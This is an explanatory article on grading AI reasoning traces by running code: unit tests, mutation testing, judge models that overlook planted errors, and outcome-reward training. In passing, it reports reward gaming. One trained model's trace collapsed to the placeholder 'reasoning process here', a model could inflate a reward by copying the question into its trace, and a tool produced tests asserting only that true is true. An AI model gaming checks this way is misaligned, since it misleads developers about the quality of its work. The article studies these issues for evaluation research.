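# Grading a model's reasoning with executable checks: test execution, mutant killing and their limits

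## Reasoning traces, tests and mutants

Most current large language models write out some working before they answer. They restate the problem, try an approach, check it and sometimes change course. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) defines it as the sequence of intermediate tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model produces before its final answer. Lim and colleagues do not assume that this text reflects how the model really reached the answer.

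Developers want to know whether a reasoning trace is good, largely because they train models on traces. Judging the text directly is slow and unreliable. When the reasoning leads to code, they often use an executable check instead, which is a program that runs on the model's output and returns a result anyone can reproduce.

### How traces become training data

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on worked examples, adjusting its parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce the same text. The examples often come from a stronger model, in which case the process is called distillation. Developers give the stronger model a task, record its trace and answer, discard the examples that look bad, and fine-tune a weaker model on the rest. The weaker model learns to imitate the reasoning as well as the answers, including any false steps that the filtering missed.

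In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times without an example to copy. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number called a reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final output. For example, it might be 1 if the answer matches the known answer or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and three of them end in the right answer. In the simplest schemes, training reinforces everything in those three attempts equally, including any wrong turns or lucky guesses.

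An outcome reward is therefore easy to compute, but it depends only on where the reasoning ended up. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Uesato and colleagues that, in mathematics, training on final answers alone can give a similar rate of wrong answers to training with feedback on each step, but that getting the steps right required step-level feedback. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that filtering fine-tuning data, designing rewards and diagnosing a model's failures all depend on telling good traces from bad ones. In a trace of a hundred connected steps, a single bad step can spoil everything after it.

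### Why a trace is hard to grade

Reasoning traces are quicker to grade against a reference, but often none exists. Programmers publish their code and tests, and almost never the thinking behind them. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation with Chain-of-Thoughts via Self-Debugging*, faced this problem when they built Repo-Smith, a pipeline that repairs tests and their attached traces together. They tried showing DeepSeek-R1 a finished test file from nilearn, a Python library of statistical and machine-learning tools, and asking it to supply the missing reasoning. Although they instructed the model not to refer to the existing tests, its trace mentioned a helper function that appears only in the test file and went straight to the layout of the finished file. Such a trace explains tests the model has already seen, so it is poor training for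 a model that will have to write tests from the code alone.

Fluent text can also contain errors that readers easily miss. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from security analysis. A program had a use-after-free bug: it released memory and later read from it. A model correctly reported the bug but attributed it to the wrong function, which only removed an entry from an index. An outdated comment in the code suggested that this function released the memory, and the model's explanation matched the comment rather than the code. A second model, assigned to judge the explanation, made the same mistake and accepted it.

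Two security experts read four models' explanations of 64 pairs of functions, each made up of a vulnerable version and its repaired version. Depending on the model, 19 to 34% of the responses contained claims that nobody could verify from the code provided, such as how another function behaves. Sonnet-5 cited outside knowledge, such as published vulnerability reports, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

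Having people grade the traces does not solve the problem, because even careful readers often disagree. For *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a study of models that reason about sound, two people compared each of 96 pairs of traces and chose the one with better reasoning. They agreed half the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.09. Asking a narrower question does not necessarily help. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science graduate students looked for the step at which an AI agent's failed run had gone wrong. Across 310 pairs of annotations, the two annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Those runs record actions more than reasoning, so the results apply only loosely to reasoning traces.

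Readers also misjudge which trace formats help them. Lim and colleagues asked 50 people to evaluate traces in six formats, some with a single planted error. The participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step traces. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on traces without errors.

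Checking reasoning by hand is also slow. *Hard2Verify* (2025), from Salesforce AI Research, took more than 500 hours of human labour to label every step of 200 model-written solutions to hard mathematics problems as right or wrong, or about two and a half hours per solution. At that pace, checking Repo-Smith's 74,518 training examples by hand would take more than 180,000 hours. The comparison is rough, since olympiad mathematics is probably slower to check than most unit tests, but even a tenth of that time would be more than most research groups could manage.

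### What model judges miss

The usual way to save the labour is to have another language model grade the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) measured how well this works in CoT-Pass@k, an existing metric that counts a solution as a success only if its answer is right and a judge model approves the reasoning.

They started from 720 correctly answered solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made five versions of each. One version stayed as it was. In the second, a script changed one number in the middle of the working and left the final answer correct. In the third, it deleted the last quarter of the working and put the correct answer back at the end. The fourth version had a wrong final answer after untouched working, and in the fifth the same wrong value replaced the right one everywhere it occurred.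 Because a script made every edit, nobody had to decide afterwards which versions were faulty. Three judge models then read each version three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judges accepted these percentages:

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number wrong mid-way, answer right | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of working deleted, answer right | 85 | 92 | 87 |
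| Only the final answer wrong | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Wrong answer carried through the working | 25 | 54 | 62 |

A wrong number in the middle of the working made no measurable difference to any judge's verdicts. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but they rejected fewer when the wrong value ran through the whole solution, even though that version contains more errors. Their verdicts seem to depend mostly on whether the answer matches the working. R1-distill, the judge the metric was designed for, accepted most wrong answers.

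Some of these edits may have been too mild to matter. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number affected later steps, and a lenient grader might forgive an error in a side calculation. That would not explain the results in the last row of the table, however. A more serious limit is that none of the three judges is a flagship model and all the problems were mathematical.

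Stronger judges do better but still miss many faulty steps. Wang and colleagues ran several on the human-labelled solutions of *Hard2Verify*. Opus-4.6 found 62.5% of the steps the annotators had marked as faulty. The best single judge, gpt-5.4, had recall and precision in the high 70s to low 80s, so it missed roughly one faulty step in five.

Judges also reject correct reasoning. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, gave three open models worked solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The models accepted 92 to 98% of correct solutions that took the usual route, but rejected 76 to 85% of correct solutions that took an unusual step, such as doubling both sides first. A filter built on such a judge would discard much of the sound reasoning that looks unfamiliar.

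Results also depend on the choice of judge. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used three judges to check the same 300 science solutions for shortcuts that avoid the analysis a problem is meant to test. The Gemini and Claude judges each flagged about 26% of the solutions and largely agreed on which ones, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

A high catch rate can be misleading. Mohammadi planted faults in the runs of a scripted customer-support agent and showed a judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge still flagged 34 to 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the fault-free originals of those runs exactly as often, so it had not detected the faults. The same model, when shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. I don't think this shows that model judges work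 in general, because the support desk followed a short written procedure and a smaller model with the same instructions flagged 397 of 400 runs.

### Grading what runs

When a model's reasoning produces code that runs, the developer can avoid some of these problems by checking whether the code does what it should instead of scoring the prose.

Hua and colleagues say the main advantage of their approach is that a machine can measure properties of the test file a trace produces, whereas the quality of the trace itself is subjective. How much evidence a good result gives about the quality of the trace is a separate problem.

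The basic tools are easiest to see on a small function. It computes an entrance fee, which is 0 if the visitor's age is below 18 and 10 otherwise:

```python
def fee(age):
    if age < 18:
        return 0
    return 10
```

A unit test is a short program that calls a piece of code (the code under test) and contains an assertion, which is a statement of what the result must be. If the assertion is false, the test fails.

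```python
def test_fee_at_18():
    assert fee(18) == 10
```

The function returns 10 for an 18-year-old visitor, so the test passes. Real projects keep many such tests in a test file. The file also imports the code under test and usually has a few helper functions that set up data.

Coverage is the share of lines or branches in the code under test that the tests run. This test runs the `if` line and the last line but never reaches `return 0`, so it covers two of the three lines in the function body and one of the two branches.

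Coverage records that a line ran. It does not record whether the test would have noticed a mistake there, and for that developers use mutants. A mutant is a copy of the code under test with one small deliberate fault:

```python
def fee(age):
    if age <= 18:
        return 0
    return 10
```

Here `<` has become `<=`, so an 18-year-old gets in free. The test asserts 10 but gets 0, so it fails. A test kills a mutant when it passes on the original code but fails on the mutant, as this one does. Without the assertion, the test would still call the function and have the same coverage on the original code, but the mutant would survive.

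When a model's output is itself a test, passing on correct code is weak evidence that the test is good, because a test that asserts nothing also passes. Running the test on mutants checks whether it also fails when it should. The mutation score measures this for a set of tests as the share of mutants they kill.

Mutation testing is much older than language models. Richard Lipton proposed it in a student paper in 1971, and the usual reference is *Hints on Test Data Selection* by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978). They observed that tests which uncover simple errors are in many cases also effective at uncovering much more complex ones, and called this the coupling effect. This is why mutation testing uses faults as trivial as a changed comparison sign. They also assumed that a competent programmer's program is already close to a correct one, so small departures from it are the ones worth testing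 for. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) returned to this assumption.

Both ideas concern human programmers, and software testing researchers have disputed ever since whether planted faults are a fair substitute for real ones. A language model's mistakes may not stay as close to the correct program as a competent programmer's do. The practice of planting a known fault and checking whether it is noticed has nevertheless spread well beyond code. Mohammadi explicitly connects it to mutation testing, and the altered solutions that Taşaltı and colleagues give their judges are effectively mutants, although they are not called that.

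## What a passing check says about the reasoning

Before building tests, a developer has to determine whether this kind of work can be graded by running the output, and how much a pass would show about the reasoning behind it.

The `fee` function is a favourable case. A model testing it might reason that the price changes at 18 and that visitors of exactly 18 pay in full, so a test should call `fee(18)` and expect 10. This test passes on the original code and kills the mutant that uses `<=`. If the model had misread the comparison, it would probably have expected 0, and the test would have failed. The run therefore gives some information about the reasoning without anyone reading it.

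The same test can also come from worse reasoning. The model might write that `<` is true when both sides are equal, fail to apply this a few lines later, and still give 10 as the expected result. The test file would be identical, and so would every score computed from it.

### What the substitution offers and requires

The main advantage of grading code by running it is repeatability. Two people who run the same tests on the same code should get the same result, whereas model judges can disagree about the same solution. A developer can run one set of tests on the outputs of two versions of a model and know that any difference in the results does not come from the grader. Running tests is also faster than reading traces by hand. A test file usually runs in seconds, so a developer can filter tens of thousands of traces and filter again whenever the model changes.

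These advantages only help if the reasoning shaped the output. If a model settles on an answer before writing the trace, a test of the answer measures whatever produced that answer, which could pass with almost anything in the trace.

The output also has to run. Hu and colleagues collected explanations of security bugs written in prose, which no program can execute. Even code often fails to run successfully. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.6-flash, write 14,320 tests for 895 complicated Java functions, and 19.7% of the tests did not run successfully. The causes ranged from compilation errors to wrong assertions, which accounted for 15.6% of the failures, or about 3% of all the tests.

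Finally, a check needs a standard for what counts as correct. Competition problems come with official answers. For unit tests, the standard is usually the current behavior of the code under test, so a test that records an existing bug will pass. Many tasks have no such standard. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program computes the outcome reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this as the standard way to train reasoning models, but one that works only for checkable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming.

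An incomplete specification also makes a fail harder to interpret, because a fail counts against the reasoning only if the model had the information to do better. *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,023 pieces of code that three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) had written for real software projects. Tests rejected 813 of them. Experienced developers and students then read the traces behind the rejected code. They attributed 53.6% of the problems to task descriptions that left out details or context the model needed, and 40.1% to the model's own misunderstandings and poor planning.

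### What no run measures

Some qualities of a reasoning trace don't affect the output, so executable checks can't measure them. A clear argument and ten pages of repetition can produce the same test file and get the same score. The difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to learn from the explanation, decide whether to trust it, or fine-tune another model on it, though hardly to a developer who only wants the tests.

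A sensible choice of what to test does affect the output, but the usual scores barely reflect it. Two test suites can run the same lines of a function even if one uses only ordinary inputs and the other also uses empty and negative ones. For `fee`, a careful tester would ask what should happen for an age of −5. The function returns 0, as it does for a child, but perhaps it should report an error. Tests can reach full coverage and kill every mutant of the comparison even if nobody considered negative ages.

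Shi and colleagues measured how often models make such choices. For each function, they listed the special inputs and unusual paths that its code calls for and counted how many the generated tests covered. Among tests that ran, the models covered Boolean inputs more than 93% of the time on average. They covered null inputs (the absence of a value) in 34.8% of applicable cases, empty ones in 38.8% and negative ones in 23.8%. Tests rarely checked error-handling code, scoring 0.100 for it on a scale from 0 to 1. The same gaps appeared in simple functions, so difficult code alone does not explain them.

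This work also shows that something no run measures can become measurable. Once someone has listed the inputs that deserve a test, a program can check for them, though choosing what goes on the list still takes judgement. Shi and colleagues derive their list from the code itself, from which one can tell that a function accepts negative numbers but not whether any user will ever enter one.

### A hundred traces

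Suppose a model produces 100 traces, each with an output. In 40 of them the reasoning is sound and the output is right. In the other 60 the reasoning is unsound, but the output is still right in 12 and wrong in 48. A developer wants to keep the sound traces but can only test the outputs.

| Reasoning and output | No tests | Tests that catch half of the wrong outputs | Perfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|
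| Sound, right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Unsound, right | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Unsound, wrong | 48 | 24 | 0 |
| Traces accepted | 100 | 76 | 52 |
| Share of accepted traces that are sound | 40% | 53% | 77% |

If the tests catch a share *c* of the wrong outputs, the share of accepted traces with sound reasoning is 40 / (52 + 48(1 − *c*)). Better tests can raise this share to at most 77%, because the 12 lucky traces have right outputs and no test of those outputs can remove them. With perfect tests, the lucky traces make up the other 23% of accepted traces.

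The number of lucky traces depends on the kind of output. If the 60 unsound traces had each ended in a yes-or-no guess, about 30 would have been right. Even perfect tests would then have passed about 70 traces, of which 40, or 57%, were sound. A program that has to give the right result on fifty different inputs is much harder to get right by luck. A developer who cannot improve the tests may therefore still raise the share of sound traces among those that pass by asking for an output that is harder to guess.

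In practice, sound reasoning sometimes ends in a wrong output. If that happened to 10 of the 40 sound traces in the example, perfect tests would pass the other 30 along with the 12 lucky traces, so 71% of the passing traces would be sound. Tests also sometimes reject a right output, which discards good traces and can lower the sound share further.

### How often right outputs rest on flawed reasoning

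The best direct evidence comes from a task in which a model reads a short program and predicts its return value. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, gave six small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, 479 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each model had to explain its predictions. Conversational models got up to five attempts and were told when an attempt was wrong. The correct predictions were then sorted by human expert analysis into those with sound reasoning and those with flawed reasoning.

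The results for five of the models, converted to outcomes per 100 programs, can be set beside the example above:

| Model | Right, sound | Right, flawed | Wrong | Sound share after perfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 54 | 8 | 38 | 87% |
| SemCoder | 40 | 8 | 52 | 84% |
| GraniteCode | 20 | 14 | 66 | 58% |
| Mistral | 16 | 16 | 68 | 50% |
| Llama3.2 | 16 | 25 | 59 | 39% |

About half of the correct predictions by the sixth model, CodeGemma, were based on flawed reasoning, a share close to Mistral's. The worked example's 77% is well within the range. Comparing models by their pass rates can also mislead. In the table, Llama3.2 predicted more outputs correctly than GraniteCode (41 against 34) but reasoned soundly about fewer programs.

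A second experiment suggests that many correct predictions were fragile. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska rewrote the programs without changing what they do, for example by renaming a variable or swapping the two branches of an `if`. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy changed little, staying between 55 and 62% for each kind of change, but it often got different programs right. It predicted correctly for 93% of the programs in at least one version, compared with 62% in the original version alone. On CRUXEval, a set of 800 short functions for which nobody graded the reasoning, the figures were 73% and 60%. Extra attempts alone would account for some of this increase, but a model that had worked out what a program does should still answer correctly after a variable is renamed.

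When stronger models write code that passes, the reasoning behind it is less often faulty. Zhang and colleagues also read the traces behind the 210 pieces of code that passed their tests, and found errors in 11.9% of them, or about 25 traces. They explain that the model often departed from its faulty plan and wrote correct code from general knowledge. When the trace was correct, 18.5% of the code still failed, mainly because the model did not follow the steps it had written. The 11.9% is a rough guide at best for current systems, because the sample is small and the models are nearly two years old.

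*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of the same kind of prediction task. It asked four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to work out the outputs of 427 code snippets, with 12 inputs for each. The models were right 85 to 98% of the time. The study sorted the failures into nine types, and almost half were computation errors, such as a wrong sum or a failed conversion to binary. Because only traces that ended in a wrong output were annotated, the study does not show how many of the right outputs came from bad reasoning.

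In one of the nine types, the working is correct but the final answer is wrong. In one case, Gemini carried out every step correctly and arrived at the string "aaayyyaba", but then reported "aaayyyaab". This type accounted for 116 of roughly 1,400 failures on valid inputs, or about 8%. An output check discards these traces even though their steps are correct.

The high accuracy in this study limits how many traces the check can filter out. If a model is right 95 times out of 100, even a perfect test removes only five traces, and the 95 it accepts include any that reached the right output through flawed reasoning. A pass therefore becomes less informative about the reasoning as models get better at the task, and developers need harder tasks to keep the check useful.

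### Whether training on passes improves the reasoning

Filtering keeps traces that pass the check by luck. Reinforcement learning might do better, because the model keeps producing new attempts and a lucky method may not keep working. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of this argument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, with a theorem and experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model.

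Their theorem concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. It takes the outcome rewards *R* (1 or 0) for a group of attempts at the same problem and converts each into an advantage:

$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

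Let *p* be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the probability that correct reasoning gives a right answer, and β the probability that incorrect reasoning does. Wen and colleagues assume that α is larger than β and call this logical coherence. In a large group, the average reward is then *p*α + (1 − *p*)β, and the average advantages are:

$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

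The first is positive and the second is negative whenever α exceeds β. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

For the 100 traces, *p* is 0.4, α is 1, and β is 12/60, or 0.2. The average advantage is about +0.96 for sound traces and −0.64 for unsound ones. But the algorithm updates the model on individual traces. Each of the 12 lucky traces has a right answer, so it gets +0.96, the same as a sound one. The average for unsound traces is negative only because the 48 with wrong outputs get −1.04 each.

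If training multiplied the rewarded traces and removed the others, the 40 sound traces and the 12 unsound ones would grow at the same rate. The sound share would rise from 40% to 77% and stay there, just as with a perfect filter. For the share to rise further, training has to favour sound methods over lucky ones, which can happen when a sound method keeps working on new problems and a lucky guess does not. If the unsound traces share a shortcut that works reliably, training won't necessarily favour the sound ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that a model may have learned a bias that happens to give right answers and that training could then reinforce it.

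Their experiments address a dispute about what this kind of training achieves. Researchers often report Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts at a problem is right. Trained models win when K is small, but the untrained base model often catches up when it gets hundreds of attempts. Some researchers concluded that training adds no new reasoning and only makes existing solutions easier to find. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's late successes were lucky, and therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning. If *D* of *G* sampled attempts have both a right answer and correct reasoning, the score is:

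$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

The fraction is the probability that K attempts drawn from the *G* include none of the *D* good ones.

On the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model scored clearly higher on this measure for every K up to 1,024, even where the base model had caught up on plain Pass@K. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so memorised answers cannot explain the result. The lead was much less clear on two easier problem sets, and it disappeared on Minerva, which contains many physics questions unlike those in the training data.

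Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and followed it step by step. The share of right answers with correct reasoning began to rise almost immediately and kept rising, so training improved the reasoning behind right answers as well as making them more common. But the rise was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

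The weakness of this evidence is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that decided which traces were correct. Taşaltı and colleagues later found that R1-distill, the judge this metric was built around, overlooked wrong numbers in the working. A lenient judge would raise both models' scores without necessarily creating a gap between them, but it could create one if its verdicts depended on how complete a solution looks. As precautions, Wen and colleagues had the judge assess each trace several times, reported results under lenient and strict voting rules, and checked some of the hardest problems by hand. The lead remained under the strictest rule. Their result is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning in competition mathematics, but it does not reliably measure by how much.

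### Invalid traces that help

A judge is unnecessary if a program can check every step of the task. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled to reach it and the estimated distance left. Each line of a trace records a cell that the algorithm has opened (added to its list) or closed (finished with). A checker replays the model's trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall, closes a cell that was never opened, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

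Models trained on 500,000 correct traces often produced an invalid trace and then a correct path. On one family of cave-like mazes with loops, the model solved 56.2% of new examples, and 81.1% of those solutions had a valid trace. After further training with GRPO, it solved 89.1%, but only 43.4% of those solutions had a valid trace. Per 100 mazes, correct paths with valid traces fell from about 46 to 39, while those with invalid traces rose from about 11 to 50.

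This result is in tension with the theorem. The checker accepts a trace only if it leads to the path given, so valid traces always come with right answers and α is at least as large as β by construction, yet the share of valid traces fell. The theorem describes a simplified update on the training problems, and these were new mazes, so the result does not strictly contradict it. But it suggests that the average advantage is not enough to predict how the reasoning will change. On another family of mazes, without loops, GRPO raised accuracy from 79.9 to 89.6% while validity stayed at 97 to 98%, so GRPO does not always reduce validity.

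Valmeekam and colleagues then went further and trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the problem. They kept the mazes and the correct paths but shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the record of a search through some other maze. None of these models' traces were valid, yet the models did as well as those trained on correct traces, and often better:

| Training data | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
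|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | not reported |
| Correct traces and solutions | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Shuffled traces and solutions | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Each column gives the share of new mazes solved by a model that had trained on mazes of the same family.

When Valmeekam and colleagues instead shuffled only a small part of the traces, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share grew. They infer that traces help by being consistent rather than by being correct. Alternatively, the model may have learned to ignore the content of the shuffled traces but benefited from having extra tokens in which to compute. A language model starts a fresh computation for each token it writes, and *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the tokens so far as the state carried from one computation to the next. Tokens can carry that state whatever they mean to someone who reads them as English.

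Mazes are far from ordinary programming, and these models had never seen natural language. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a pretrained language model, on the same data, but that is still a test on mazes. Developers often judge a set of filtered traces by fine-tuning a model on them and measuring its accuracy. If accuracy rises, the traces were useful for training, but the maze results show that they may still be unsound, since traces from the wrong maze can raise accuracy by more than 70 percentage points.

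A small arithmetic experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. With outcome rewards, accuracy rose from 33 to 54%, while the share of logically valid traces fell from 56 to 40%. Rewarding only steps whose numbers matched a reference solution brought accuracy to 64%, but validity fell to 22% as the model wrote long and often contradictory working. A mixture of nine parts step reward to one part outcome reward gave 61% accuracy and 60% validity. The validity figures come from only 45 questions, so the fall from 56 to 40% amounts to seven traces, and the validity ranking could easily change in a larger sample.

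### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

A trace can also be true and still have no influence on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this by cutting a trace short at different points, making the model answer immediately, and checking whether the missing part affected the answer.

Their measure is called the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). For a question *q*, a trace of *T* tokens and the model's final answer *y*, let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives *y* after reading the question and only the first *k* tokens of the trace. With the full trace this probability is $p_T$. Then:

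$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

A Bernoulli distribution describes an event with two outcomes, here whether or not the model gives the answer *y*. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 from the first token onwards, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 0.05 for the first nine tenths of the trace and then jumps to 0.95, CIR is about 0.64 (using base-2 logarithms).

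The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace makes sense on its own. Yu and colleagues delete any statement of the final answer from the trace and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 if not. A low score means that the trace is too vague for anyone to follow without the question. A high score is weaker evidence, because a trace can omit steps and still lead to one answer.

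Neither measure tests whether the steps are true, because a model can rely completely on a false step and a reader can follow that step to the same wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, including number puzzles, ciphers and matrix operations. CIR fell in 19 of the 40 and SR fell in 17. CIR ended below 0.1 in 18 tasks, which suggests that the model had largely settled on the answer before it began to write. The extreme case was Llama3.2-3B on a logic puzzle called futoshiki. The instructions marked where the model should put its working with the placeholder "reasoning process here", and by the end of training its entire trace was those three words.

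They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same tasks without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model without reasoning did about as well, with an average accuracy difference of 0.053. On tasks where either measure had ended high, reasoning improved final accuracy by 0.18. So for many of these tasks, the reward gave the model no incentive to use its trace.

This helps to reconcile the maze and puzzle results with those of Wen and colleagues. CIR and SR rose reliably only in tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. When Yu and colleagues trained the same way on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11 to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The most likely explanation is that outcome rewards improve reasoning when the model cannot get the answer without it, which is usually true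 of competition mathematics but not of many puzzles. A model may be able to write a plausible unit test for a familiar kind of function without reasoning, but it has to trace the logic of an unfamiliar one. Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, but in a 7-billion-parameter model SR generally improved with training.

One of the two remedies Yu and colleagues found is to fine-tune the model on a few expert traces before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks in which both measures had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions as if for a student. They fine-tuned on the reasoning without the final answers. CIR rose from about 0.05 with no expert traces to about 0.4 with 64, and SR rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy rose from roughly 0.3 without expert traces to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets.

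The other remedy needs no expert. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

α and β are weights, and setting both to 1 worked best. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone.

A model could cheat the SR reward by copying the question into the trace, since the second model would then have the question in both conditions. Yu and colleagues therefore removed any paraphrase of the question from the traces and scored them again, and the improvement remained. However, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the original model almost never succeeded. The reward encourages a model to show and use its working, but it contains no information about how to solve the problem.

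## Building the tests and mutants, and reading the score

Once a developer has a task whose outputs can run, they need to build a check that wrong outputs are likely to fail. When the outputs are unit tests, the check runs them on the code under test and then on mutants of it. The order matters because a mistake in an early step can make the final score meaningless.

### From a test file to a score

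The developer starts with an isolated environment, usually a container or a separate project with fixed versions of the language and its libraries. Isolation keeps model-written code away from other files, and fixed versions let someone else repeat the run. Shi and colleagues gave each Java function its own small project and checked that the project compiled, that the function ran on three different calls and that its body still matched the original source. Without such precautions, a good test can fail for irrelevant reasons. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Mutation*, a benchmark of model-written tests, that mismatched package or environment versions were one of the two most common causes of failure across nine programming languages.

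The developer then runs the tests on the original code and sets aside any that fail. One successful run is not always enough, because some tests depend on the time of day or on random numbers and fail only occasionally. A test can also pass without checking anything. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, a test-writing tool called Panta returned 1,073 placeholder files whose only assertion was that true is true. The researchers removed these files before scoring.

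Next, a coverage tool records which lines and branches the remaining tests run. This takes little compute and saves time later, because a test that never reaches the changed line cannot kill the mutant.

A mutation tool then reads the source code, lists the places where one of its rules applies, and writes a copy of the program with a single change at each place. Software testers call these rules mutation operators. The common ones imitate small slips:

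| Operator | Original | Mutant | Mistake it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | `age < 18` | `age <= 18` | Wrong treatment of a boundary |
| Constant | `age < 18` | `age < 19` | Wrong threshold |
| Arithmetic | `price + tax` | `price - tax` | Wrong sign |
| Logical | `member and paid` | `member or paid` | Condition too lenient |
| Negation | `if not paid` | `if paid` | Condition reversed |

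In *STMutants*, Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026) followed this procedure for 11 industrial control programs. They always chose the closest replacement, such as `<=` for `<`, because a more drastic change is too easy to detect. Changes to constants and relational operators made up 70% of their 110 mutants, since the programs contained many numbers and comparisons.

Finally, the developer runs the tests on every mutant, with a time limit in case a change makes the program loop forever. Each mutant then counts as killed, surviving (the tests reached the change but still passed) or unreached. The denominator of the mutation score normally includes all three groups.

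Some researchers divide by the number of reached mutants instead, which can give a much higher score. A test suite that reaches 10 of 50 mutants and kills 9 scores 90% this way, but 18% when divided by all 50. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reports both versions.

### The entrance fee, mutant by mutant

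The `fee` function returns 0 for ages below 18 and 10 otherwise. Suppose a model writes two tests for it, asserting that `fee(10)` is 0 and `fee(30)` is 10. Together they run every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%. The table shows what each version of the function returns in these two tests and, in the last column, in a third test at age 18.

| Version | `fee(10)`, expects 0 | `fee(30)`, expects 10 | `fee(18)`, expects 10 |
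|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| `age <= 18` | 0 | 10 | 0 (fails) |
| `age < 19` | 0 | 10 | 0 (fails) |
| `age > 18` | 10 (fails) | 0 (fails) | 10 |
| Last line returns 11 | 0 | 11 (fails) | 11 (fails) |
| `age <= 17` | 0 | 10 | 10 |

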